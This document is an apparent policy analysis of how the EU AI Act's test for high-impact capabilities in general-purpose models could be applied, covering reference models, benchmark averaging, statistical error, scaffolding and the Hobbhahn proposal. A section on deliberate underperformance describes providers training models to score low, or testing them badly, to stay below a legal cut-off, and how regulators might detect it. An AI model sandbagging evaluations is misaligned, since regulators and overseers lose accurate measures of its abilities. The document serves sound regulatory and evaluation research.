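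Developers still have duties towards internal models that are left out of the reference set. The duty to notify the Commission can arise well before release. Providers that sign the code's safety chapter also commit to a risk framework that takes into account the models they are developing or using, as well as those they sell. They must finalise the framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. An unreleased model can therefore be scrutinised for its own risks even though it does not affect the standard for other models.

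### Models sold only outside the EU

A developer that sells a model in the United States or China but never offers it in Europe has no duties under Chapter V for that model. The model may still help set the standard for high-impact capabilities, because Article 3(64) does not limit the most advanced models to those available in the Union.

A model sold only in the United States appears to meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, so it can belong to the reference set. The strongest argument for leaving it out is that it has not yet been "placed on the market", a term that covers only the Union market. But Article 3(63) would exclude the model only if its use were also limited to research, development or prototyping, and paying customers abroad use it for other purposes.

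Counting models that are not available in the EU is also more practical. If only models available there counted, a developer's decision to delay a European launch would lower the standard for its competitors. Without Fable 5.2, the leader in November would be GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 points, and a 10% margin would put the cut-off at 55.8 instead of 58.5. The sixth-placed model, with 57 points, would then qualify, even though neither the model nor the state of the technology had changed. Evaluators in Europe can assess a foreign model using results published elsewhere, although there may be less evidence if the developer restricts access to customers in its own country.

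### The date of the comparison

Article 3(64) also does not specify when to compare a model with the others. The Commission makes the comparison at the time of notification. This gives the provider an answer before it has to organise evaluations and security, but the model may not exist yet. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers should notify the Commission when they commit the computing resources for training, a few days to two weeks before it starts. The largest training runs then take two to six months. At notification, an evaluator can only compare a forecast of the new model's abilities with those recorded in the most advanced current models. Competitors may have released more capable models by the time the new one comes out.

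A comparison at release can use the finished model, which anyone with access can test. However, Recital 111 of the Act points to an earlier assessment, since it allows the thresholds and benchmarks to take account of how a model "will be placed on the market". The best solution may be to decide provisionally at notification whether the planned model counts as one of the most advanced, then check that decision shortly before release.

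The third option is to compare models continuously. This follows the present tense of Article 51, which places a model in the upper tier if it "has" high-impact capabilities, and it keeps the group of most advanced models close to the frontier. It also makes a model's status unstable. GPT-6 Astra shared first place when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported its results on 9 September. Less than eleven weeks later, it was eight points, or 12%, behind Fable 5.2. If the group included only models within 10% of the top score, GPT-6 Astra would have qualified at release and dropped out before the end of November.

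Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that the regulator update the tests and the threshold every six months. A model could still drop out, but only on dates providers knew in advance. Because models keep improving, a list that is a few months old sets a lower standard than the current frontier, so more new models would match it towards the end of each period. That error is the safer one for a law meant to prevent harm, but it would burden the extra providers. A provider could also delay a release until just after an update so that its model faced the higher standard, so the regulator would still need a way to act between updates.

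## What it takes to match or exceed them

After fixing the reference set and the date, an evaluator still has to compare the new model with the leading models. Most models match or exceed the leaders in some abilities and trail them in others. Article 3(64) does not specify which abilities count, how far a model can fall short and still count as a match, or what help it may use during a test.

### Every capability, an average or any one

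Under an all-round reading, a model has to match the leaders in every capability. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives this reading some support, because "the capabilities recorded" suggests the whole record rather than a selection. The reading also keeps the upper tier small, but the tier could end up empty because different models lead in different subjects. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models through four benchmarks in early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini did best overall, with 95% in competition mathematics and 97% in programming, but OpenAI's o1-preview beat it in general knowledge (81% to 79%) and advanced science (72% to 66%). No model matched the best score on all four. A provider could also escape classification by leaving its model weak at one skill that few customers need.

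Under a single-capability reading, matching the leaders in any one capability is enough. The wording supports this reading. The definition does not put "the" before the new model's capabilities, and Article 51's test is whether a model "has" high-impact capabilities, which it can have alongside ordinary ones. The Act's purpose supports it too, since a model that excels only at finding software flaws could still help an attacker break into a power company. But this reading covers far too many models. On an easy benchmark where the leaders score 99%, many cheap models also score 99%, and their providers would all owe duties designed for the most advanced models. An evaluator could count only the capabilities that create systemic risk, but Article 3(64) contains no such limit.

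An average reading combines a model's results into one overall score. The definition doesn't mention averaging, but "most advanced" describes whole models, and the Commission equates having high-impact capabilities with being among the most advanced models. Under Recital 111 (on the European Commission's page), benchmarks should also be strong predictors of a model's generality, which a single skill is not. The main objection is that weak results can offset a strong one, so an average can hide the ability that makes a model dangerous.

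Two hypothetical models show where the readings differ. Suppose the leading model scores 80 on each of five tests. A specialist scores 80 on the biology test and 50 on the other four, an average of 56. An all-rounder scores 77 on every test.

| Reading | Specialist | All-rounder, exact match required | All-rounder, 5% shortfall allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every capability | No | No | Yes |
| Average | No | No | Yes |
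| Any one capability | Yes | No | Yes |

The specialist's status depends on which reading is used, and allowing a 5% tolerance doesn't change it. The all-rounder's status depends only on the tolerance. The same would be true of a specialist in hacking.

The average reading seems the best fit for a test that applies automatically, because the Commission can still designate a specialist model individually. Designation is slower, though, and according to the European Commission's guidelines, the provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. A model that equals the best hackers could therefore be on sale for months before those duties apply. Such a model would be easy to miss under the proposal from Hobbhahn and colleagues, which combines a weighted average with minimum scores. A model that scored below an illustrative 65% in general knowledge would be excluded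 before anyone tested its programming.

A narrower model would not be compared with the most advanced models at all, because the test covers only general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* concludes that the protein model ESM3 currently escapes meaningful regulation under the Act. Even its smallest version used about ten times the compute in the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models, but it neither reads nor writes human language. Designation alone would not solve this, because it also applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission would first have to accept that a wide range of tasks within protein biology is general enough to qualify.

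### Whether one score can represent many abilities

An average is a fair summary only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Psychologists have studied this question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. He explained this with a single general factor. Researchers test such explanations with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of hidden quantities that would reproduce the pattern of scores.

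Most studies of language models find a strong general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two early studies, in which the average correlations between tests were 0.56 and 0.73 (1 would mean that the tests rank models identically). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in scores. The figure was 69% in the smaller trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks.

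These results support averaging as a way to separate strong models from weak ones, but they are less helpful near the frontier, where the legal line falls. Krakauer points out that late models are better than early ones at everything, so a sample that mixes them exaggerates how closely abilities are correlated. When he compared only models from the same period, on four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92% of the variance in 2023 and early 2024 but 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The last group contains only four models, too few to establish a decline, though one would expect a decline if developers now specialise.

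Even if a general factor explains 75% of the variance in benchmark scores, a specialized model can still score well above what that factor predicts on some benchmarks. The unexplained 25% corresponds to a typical error half as large as the original spread, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. If scores on a benchmark typically lie 20 points from the mean, the general factor predicts them to within about 10 points, and that error is far larger than the gaps between leading models.

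A measure of general ability is also a poor substitute for a measure of safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explains only 47% of the variance and fits the data badly. Three factors explain 77%. One of them reflects how strictly a model refuses requests, and it is almost unrelated to the factor behind a test of truthfulness. These benchmarks mostly measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do, so the results are not evidence against averaging capability scores. But they make it doubtful that any single score could also predict systemic risk, which the benchmarks should do under Recital 111.

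The choice of averaging formula matters less than whether a model must pass in every domain. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary mean with a harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily. The paper is about general-purpose status, but the same arithmetic applies to high-impact capabilities. Across 15 language models with ability scores from about 0.6 to 5.3, the two means never differed by more than 0.14, because most of the models had fairly even abilities. Requiring a pass in every domain quickly excluded models as the pass mark rose.

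### How close is close enough

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a slightly different selection would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With an accuracy of 80% on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. GPQA-diamond, the science benchmark that Hobbhahn and colleagues used, has 198 questions, close to the 200 in this example.

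A comparison involves two uncertain scores. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or 4.0 points. A two-point gap is half of that, and two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 62% of the time. A gap has to reach nearly eight points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. For a two-point gap to be significant, the test would need about 3,100 questions.

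Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because some of the luck cancels out. Suppose the leader alone answers 14 of the 200 questions correctly, the new model alone answers 10 correctly, and they agree on the rest. The gap is still two points, and its standard error falls only to about 2.4 points. Tests of agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) often have fewer tasks because each is expensive to run. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest saving money by using 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of a single score would be 5.7 points.

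Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how such errors would affect their ranking by adding random noise of 2.5 points to the scores. This reversed the order of fewer than 2% of model pairs. But the legal test depends on how models rank near the cut-off, and those positions are much less secure. In the example, the cut-off is the combined score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 0.993, and the next model, Mistral Large, has 0.942. Four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond would have put Mistral Large above the cut-off.

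Chance also affects the three readings differently. Suppose a model is compared with the leader on ten independent tests of 200 questions each, and must score at least as high as the leader to match it. A model equal to the leader in ability has about an even chance of doing so on each test. It would pass all ten only about once in a thousand attempts, so it would almost always fail the all-round reading. A model that is four points worse at everything has a 16% chance of matching the leader on any one test and an 82% chance of doing so at least once in ten, so it would usually meet the single-capability reading. Averaging the ten tests cuts the standard error of the gap with the leader from 4.0 points to about 1.3, which is enough to distinguish the equal model from the worse one.

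Some tolerance is therefore necessary. The rule should first set an acceptable shortfall, say five points, and then require enough questions to establish whether the model is within it. Suppose the leader scores 82% and the new model 80%. With 200 questions, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about ten points behind to six points ahead, so the result is inconclusive. With 2,000 questions, the range runs from 4.4 points behind to 0.4 ahead, and the model matches. "No statistically significant difference" would be a bad definition of a match because using fewer questions makes it easier to meet. On a 50-task test, a model could trail the leader by 15 points and still count as equal.

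### Tools, scaffolding and thinking time

A test will understate a model's abilities if it gives the model too little chance to show them, and adding more questions does not fix this. Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities, for example with clearer instructions or worked examples. Scaffolding is software that lets a model work in steps by passing its commands to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and returning the results. Models can also use extra computation when answering, known as inference-time compute, to reason at greater length or try a problem several times.

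The effects can be large. If a model solves a programming problem on 30% of attempts, it has an 83% chance of producing at least one correct solution in five independent attempts, and it can identify that solution if it can run the programs and check the results. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most of the best results on MMLU-Pro, which they use to measure general knowledge, came from elaborate setups, such as showing the model 32 worked examples and choosing the best of eight answers. Their procedure allows step-by-step reasoning but no examples, and runs MMLU-Pro once.

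The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 shows how a test condition can reverse a result. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, it ranked 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. It scored 7% on GPQA-diamond, where random guessing among four options would score about 25%. Krakauer, using published results, ranked R1 joint first with o1-preview among 19 models, well above GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the cut-off in the trial, so a token limit was enough to put R1 below it. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the fault and present their table only as an illustration, but a provider that wanted a low score could create the same fault on purpose.

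The ordinary meaning of "capability" favours testing models under generous conditions, and so does the remark in Recital 111 that a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer after release. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that the best possible scaffolding is unnecessary because the evaluator only needs to compare models. They would provide a command line, Python and a file-editing tool. This works if better scaffolding would help every model about equally. But if only one developer has trained its model to use tools for hours at a time, a basic setup would hide most of that model's advantage.

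Testing models under equal conditions matters at least as much as testing them under generous ones. Leading developers usually publish results from their models' best settings, so a new model tested without tools or at low effort would seem less capable than it is by comparison. Burden and colleagues recommend specifying the tools in advance, giving every model the same ones and allowing no human help during the test. An evaluator could also run each model with its provider's own scaffolding and count the higher of the two scores, for the leading models as well as the new one. This would require more testing, but no model would fall short merely because the shared setup suited it poorly.

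### The model and the system around it

Scaffolding also raises a legal difficulty, because Article 3(64) compares models, while most tools belong to the system built around a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict boundary, under which a model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. Under this definition, a stored system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), a searchable database and an agent's memory are parts of the system. A small set of extra parameters trained to adjust the model is part of the model.

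An evaluator cannot test a model in this strict sense on its own, because it needs some interface to receive questions and return answers. The existing record is also about systems rather than bare models. Sun and colleagues observe that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has called such documents "system cards" since GPT-4, and that Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. If only bare models counted, much of the evidence about the leading models would be unusable.

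The practical solution is to keep the system constant and change the model. A language model connected to a chess program will play superb chess, but so will a much weaker language model connected to the same program, so the skill comes from the program. If one model completes twice as many software projects as another with identical tools, the difference comes from the models. This approach is compatible with the Commission's guidelines. In them, the Commission advises providers who dispute their classification to submit information on expected tool use and context length (the amount of text a model can handle at once), which suggests that it cares about what a model can do in normal use.

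The guidelines also treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle. A provider that trains a released model to use tools better therefore does not create a new model, but it may give the existing one high-impact capabilities.

### The Remote Labor Index

Two reasonable measures can still give different results for the same models. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and records how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

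A gap of 20 points is too large to be due to chance, since its standard error would be about 4.5 points even with only 200 projects. But in the same month, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Fable scored 65. With a tolerance of 15%, GPT-6 Astra would match Fable on that index but not on the Remote Labor Index, where it scored barely half as much.

The length of the tasks may account for part of the difference. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 91.5% of the time completes 41% of projects, and a model that gets each step right 85.5% of the time completes 21%. The weaker model's success rate is within 7% of the stronger one's on each step, but only about half as high on whole projects. In real projects, agents can notice and correct mistakes, but small differences in reliability still add up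 over long tasks.

Finished projects are a better guide than short questions to what a user can accomplish with a model, including an attacker whose plan needs many steps. But freelance projects reveal little about skill in biology, and grading by reviewers is less consistent than grading against an answer key. An average over many kinds of test would include the Remote Labor Index without letting it decide the result alone. The evaluator would still have to choose the tests and the unit of scoring before setting a tolerance, because 10% of a score on short questions represents a very different gap in ability from 10% on whole projects.

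## Measuring high-impact capabilities with benchmarks

Deciding whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models requires tests, but the Act does not name any. Article 51(1)(a), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls only for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes that this leaves technical experts to decide what high-impact capabilities are. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to supplement the benchmarks by delegated act when necessary.

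The Commission does not appear to have used its power to name benchmarks. RTR's *Companion legislation*, a guide from the Austrian communications regulator, lists ten powers to adopt delegated acts under the AI Act, including this one, and reports that the Commission has used none of them. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from early 2026 prioritized a review of the compute threshold and listed "systemic-risk criteria" among the items to set aside. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission has not yet requested official technical standards for general-purpose models, which might also have settled how to test them. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 97*, the power to name benchmarks runs for five years from 1 August 2024, and nearly half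 of that time has passed.

The most detailed proposal so far is the one Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. It combines several benchmark results into one score and compares it with that of a chosen reference model. The proposal is an external study that does not represent the Commission's position, and it leaves open whether the method is legally suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

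### Six candidate tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues begin with criteria for choosing benchmarks. A benchmark should be generally accepted, which might mean that more than 100 papers cite it or that developers use it to compare their own models. It should measure a general ability, or one that the other tests don't cover. If providers are to test their own models, every question should be public. Running the test should cost no more than about $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. The benchmark must also not be saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. They propose treating a benchmark as saturated when the top three models are all within one percentage point of the maximum.

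These criteria lead to six suggestions. The last column gives the study's own view of how much room each test had left.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Room left in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge, with ten answer options per question | Some, if models get no examples or repeated attempts |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | Plenty in February |
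| MATH level 5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | Some in February |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | Possibly none by May |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 of 500 tasks | Repairing real software as an agent | Not stated |
| MLE-Bench, "lite" version | Machine-learning engineering as an agent | Not stated |

The evaluator runs the first four tests at a fixed setting for randomness. MMLU-Pro needs only one run, while the result on each of the other three is the average of three runs.

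The criteria can conflict because a new, harder benchmark may need a year or more to gather 100 citations, while the study recommends replacing saturated tests every six months. The citation count is only a suggested indicator, so a regulator could rely on developers' use of a test instead.

Public benchmark questions can also end up in a model's training data. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) note in *Bench-2-CoP* that OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on data from MATH, one of the benchmarks in the table. Such exposure can raise a model's score by more than its capabilities improve. The provider of a new model with an inflated score may then take on duties that the model's real abilities do not justify. If the reference model's score is inflated, the cut-off is too high, and other models that should meet it may not. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator keep some questions hidden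 to reveal models that do well only on the published ones.

### From four scores to one number

Benchmarks have different averages and spreads, so the method first puts them on a common scale. For each benchmark, it subtracts the tested models' average score from each model's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. A result of +1 means one standard deviation above average on any benchmark. Without this step, a benchmark that measures results in minutes or dollars could outweigh those that use percentages.

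The next step is principal component analysis, a statistical technique related to the factor analysis behind the general factor. With four benchmarks, each model is a point in a space with four axes. The first principal component is the line through this cloud of points along which they are most spread out. If models that do well on one test also do well on the others, the cloud is long and thin, and a model's position along the line summarises most of what the four scores reveal. In symbols:

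Score = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's result on benchmark i, mᵢ is the average, sᵢ is the standard deviation and wᵢ is the benchmark's weight in the first component. The sum runs over all the benchmarks. A score of zero is the average for the tested models.

Hobbhahn and colleagues demonstrated the method on 33 models, using only the four question-and-answer tests. Once the averages and weights are fixed, the expression simplifies to

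Score = 2.60 × A + 3.27 × B + 2.30 × C + 1.98 × D − 5.25

where A is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, B its result on GPQA-diamond, C on MATH level 5 and D on HumanEval, each entered as a fraction between 0 and 1. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2%, the calculation is

1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98

The published score is 0.99, which differs slightly because the weights shown in the formula are rounded. The table repeats the calculation for two more models and for a hypothetical model that answers everything correctly.

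| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score from formula | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.81 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Perfect model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.90 | – |

After standardisation, the four tests have nearly equal influence, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro. Before standardisation, GPQA-diamond seems to count for much more than HumanEval, mostly because its scores vary less between models. The standard deviation is about 15 points on GPQA-diamond and about 24 on HumanEval, so one point on GPQA-diamond is a larger share of the spread between models.

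A plain average would do almost as well as the full method, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a version of it if the regulator wants the simplest reasonable approach. On their data, averaging the four percentages ranks the top ten models in the same order as the full method does. It gives GPT-4o 63.8%, DeepSeek-V3 71.5% and Llama 3.1 405B 59.3%. A provider can check such a figure by hand and a court can follow it, which matters more here than a small gain in statistical precision.

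The study interprets the first component, which explains 69% of the variance in the standardised scores, as "general capabilities". The second component explains 18% and the third 6%. If the four tests were unrelated, each component would explain about 25%, so the tests have something in common. The label "general capabilities" is still an interpretation, because the technique finds whatever separates the tested models most, including how well the test runs worked. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* distinguishes the general improvement that comes with scale from specific capabilities, some of which may emerge abruptly in larger models. A single score can track general improvement but miss these specific capabilities.

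### The reference model and the three-step screen

The formula ranks models but does not set a cut-off for the most advanced group. Hobbhahn and colleagues set it with a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities. They chose GPT-4o only as an illustration. It scores 0.99, and nine of the 33 models qualify, including GPT-4o itself. The nine include DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama 3.1 405B, even though Meta trained the Llama model with about four times the compute that triggers the Act's presumption.

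According to the study, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was a more realistic reference by July 2025. Neither is among the 33 models, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, is. If its score of 2.79 were the cut-off, only o1-preview and o3-mini would qualify, and DeepSeek-V3 would not. Changing the reference model this way would shrink the upper tier from nine models to two, a far larger change than any refinement of the weights would make.

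Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator, based on "legal, policy and risk considerations". The definition in Article 3(64) gives the regulator less freedom, because it compares capabilities with those of the most advanced models. A regulator therefore could not keep an outdated reference model just because it seemed dangerous enough.

Running every test on every model would waste money on models that have no chance of qualifying. The study therefore proposes a screen in three steps, with percentages that are again only illustrative:

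1. Test the model on MMLU-Pro. Below 65%, it does not have high-impact capabilities and testing stops.
2. Test it on GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5. The minimum scores are 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining tests and compare the full score with the reference model's.

Llama 3.1 405B passes the first step with 73.2%. At the second step, it barely passes MATH level 5 with 45.2% but fails GPQA-diamond with 35.9%, so it is excluded before the expensive agent tests. This assumes that a model must reach both minimums, as the study's summary suggests by describing the screen as excluding models that do poorly on individual benchmarks. The wording of the second step could also mean that only models below both minimums are excluded, but Llama would fail either way because its full score is about half of GPT-4o's.

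Of the 33 models, 14 pass the first step and 11 pass the second. Nine of those 11 reach the cut-off, while Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro fall short. In this sample, the screen avoids two thirds of the expensive tests without excluding any model that would have qualified on the full score. But the sample contains no specialist models of the kind the screen could wrongly exclude.

### How stable the ranking is

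Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how robust the ranking is by adding random noise to the results and by removing benchmarks and models. They compared the new rankings with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The share of model pairs that change order is (1 − tau) / 2.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that change order |
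|---|---|---|
| Noise of 2.5 points | 0.97 | 1.7% |
| Noise of 5 points | 0.91 | 4.4% |
| Noise of 10 points | 0.82 | 9.1% |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 | 3.4% to 4.4% |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 | 5.9% to 10.0% |
| 10 random models removed | 0.99 | 0.4% |
| 30 random models removed | 0.81 | 9.3% |

With noise of 10 points, the study reports both 0.72 and 0.82, but only 0.82 corresponds to a whole number of reversed pairs among 33 models.

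Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough "for all practical intents and purposes". That is fair for a general ranking but overstates the method's robustness for a legal cut-off. Removing HumanEval changes the ranking less than removing any other benchmark, with a tau of 0.93. Yet dropping it while keeping the other published weights puts Mistral Large ahead of GPT-4o, by 4.46 to 4.44 before subtracting the constant. Mistral would then have to meet the additional duties because of a change that looks negligible in the table. Dropping HumanEval is also realistic, since it was the test closest to saturation.

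The tests also cannot show whether the ranking would change if the regulator added benchmarks. All four benchmarks in the demonstration are collections of short tasks with checkable answers, and the two agent benchmarks, which differ most from the rest, were left out. Results on long projects can differ sharply from results on short questions, as the Remote Labor Index shows, so adding a benchmark of long tasks might change a ranking that stayed the same when a short one was removed.

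Some of the underlying data are plainly wrong. The DeepSeek-R1 run failed, and the study acknowledges that other runs may have failed unnoticed. The run of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, looks like one of them. The model scored 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would give about 10%, but 80.5% on HumanEval. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH level 5, narrowly above o1-preview. The study filled a few gaps in the table with statistical estimates, and this score may be one of those estimates.

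Errors like these also affect other models' scores, because the averages, standard deviations and weights in the formula all come from the same table. In the study, removing ten models at random hardly changed the ranking, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a small group of faulty runs. A provider contesting its classification would still have good reason to demand clean data. Hobbhahn and colleagues write that a real implementation would have to be "significantly more rigorous". They also caution that nobody has fully demonstrated how to interpret the components, and that the results depend on which models and benchmarks are included. They therefore want any policy based on this method to allow for switching to a better one.

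### Saturated tests and regular updates

A model that answered every question correctly would score 4.90, and o3-mini had already reached 3.11 in early 2025. Once models approach this ceiling, the formula can no longer measure their progress. A model that answered 95% of the questions correctly on every test would score 4.39, so no later model could beat it by more than 0.51, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

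When the study appeared, o3-mini was already within five points of the maximum on both HumanEval and MATH level 5, and only GPQA-diamond was still hard for every model. Models have improved a lot since then, as the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index illustrates. The four tests could still show that a weak model is far from the frontier, but they are poor at showing which of today's leading models match one another.

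The one-point rule can also fail to detect saturation. If 4% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that gets every question right scores about 96% and never comes within a point of 100%. Hobbhahn and colleagues anticipate this and would let the regulator lower the ceiling. Someone would then have to find the faulty questions, which is hard when each question takes an expert half an hour.

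The study's general remedy is an update every six months, in which the regulator would replace saturated tests, raise the cut-off as the frontier advances, and revise the instructions for running the tests, especially those for agents. According to the study, the cut-off is unlikely to fall, since models keep improving. A multidisciplinary expert group could help choose the benchmarks.

This schedule is ambitious for an institution that has apparently not named any benchmark in more than two years. It also requires a lot of testing, because each time a benchmark is added to the formula, the regulator needs results on it from models of all capability levels, including old ones, to calculate the new weights. The new weights can change a model's score even if the model is the same, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

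A combined index based on item response theory avoids part of this difficulty. The theory, which comes from educational testing, assigns each model an ability and each question or benchmark a difficulty, and estimates both together. In a simple version, the expected share of correct answers is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

Two models with abilities of 4 and 5 would score 98.2% and 99.3% on an old benchmark with a difficulty of 0, which is almost indistinguishable. On a new benchmark with a difficulty of 4, they would score 50% and 73%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses this kind of statistical model for its Epoch Capabilities Index. As long as enough models have been tested on both benchmarks, the index can place all of them on the same scale, including models tested on only one.

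Such a scale would suit Article 3(64) because the regulator could raise the cut-off while keeping the scale. Artificial Analysis's index instead averages a current set of tests, so a model's score can drop sharply when the company changes that set, as GLM-5.3's did. But an index that gives each model a single ability score still assumes that one number describes the model well, which is doubtful near the frontier. Bias in the data also biases the index. If developers publish only favorable results, the index will overestimate their models unless someone tests them independently.

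### Deliberate underperformance

Developers normally want high scores, but some providers might want low ones to stay below a legal cut-off or to support an argument that their model should not be in the upper tier. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways to get low scores deliberately, which is often called sandbagging. The provider can train the model to do worse, either on everything or on the benchmark that lowers the total most. Or it can leave the model unchanged and test it badly, for example with poor tools.

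The three-step screen makes the first method easier. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, has a full score of 1.34 and scores 68.4% on MMLU-Pro. A model with the same results would have to lose about 13 percentage points on MMLU-Pro alone to fall below GPT-4o's full score, but only 3.5 to fail the first step of the screen. A regulator could counter this by running the full set of tests on any model that narrowly fails a step.

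The study relies partly on reputation to deter providers from submitting deliberately low scores, since a low score suggests to customers that a model is poor. This deterrent depends on customers looking at the same results as the regulator. It is weak for old benchmarks that buyers no longer follow, and weaker still if a provider can advertise results from its best settings while submitting a separate set for classification.

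Hobbhahn and colleagues would also forbid providers from training models on the test questions to raise or lower their scores. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose violations. For example, a model that does much worse on the published questions than on hidden ones of the same difficulty was probably trained to fail the published ones.

According to the study, bad testing is unlikely on the question-and-answer benchmarks because the instructions are so detailed. Yet the instructions do not specify a token limit, and the limit used in the DeepSeek-R1 run ruined it. Requiring a minimum token allowance would close that gap. The study acknowledges that it is easier to make agents underperform, since the surrounding software matters more for them.

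The most effective safeguard is probably the regulator's own testing, because a provider has much less to gain from spoiling a test that it knows the regulator can repeat. If the regulator gets substantially better results with the methods the provider claims to have used, the study proposes that the regulator's results should prevail. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets rules for organising evaluations, including how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

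### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

Even an accurate capability score does not measure danger. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) argues that a model behind the frontier can still help with a cyberattack, and that a general ability score may not reveal this risk. Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the capability proposal, suggests adding safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour. Classification would depend on a combination of high-impact capabilities and demonstrated harmful tendencies.

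To limit the cost, the testing would have two tiers. The first would give all general-purpose models a cheap set of capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, such as simulated conversations with users. The second would run targeted tests for biological, chemical, cyber and other risks on models above a minimum capability and on those meant for sensitive areas such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure. Weak models would generally skip the second tier if the first revealed no concerns.

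The available safety benchmarks are uneven. Vanschoren cites a survey that found 144 evaluation datasets, but many are narrow, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Cybersecurity benchmarks are the most mature. Tests of manipulation are at an early stage; in one, an AI tries to persuade another AI to transfer money. For loss of control, the main example is a measure by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It estimates the length of task that an agent can complete 50% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. This is a capability measure, since it shows how much a model can do alone, not whether it would resist control.

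AI Luminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, instead tests how well a model resists prompts designed to elicit dangerous or illegal output. Many models fail more than 10% of the time. A high failure rate may only mean that the provider did a poor job of training the model to refuse. A more capable model with stricter training could pass the same test and still be more dangerous once someone removed its safeguards. Prandi and colleagues also cite research finding that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect general capability and scale. If so, a second trigger based on such benchmarks could favour the models the Act is most meant to cover.

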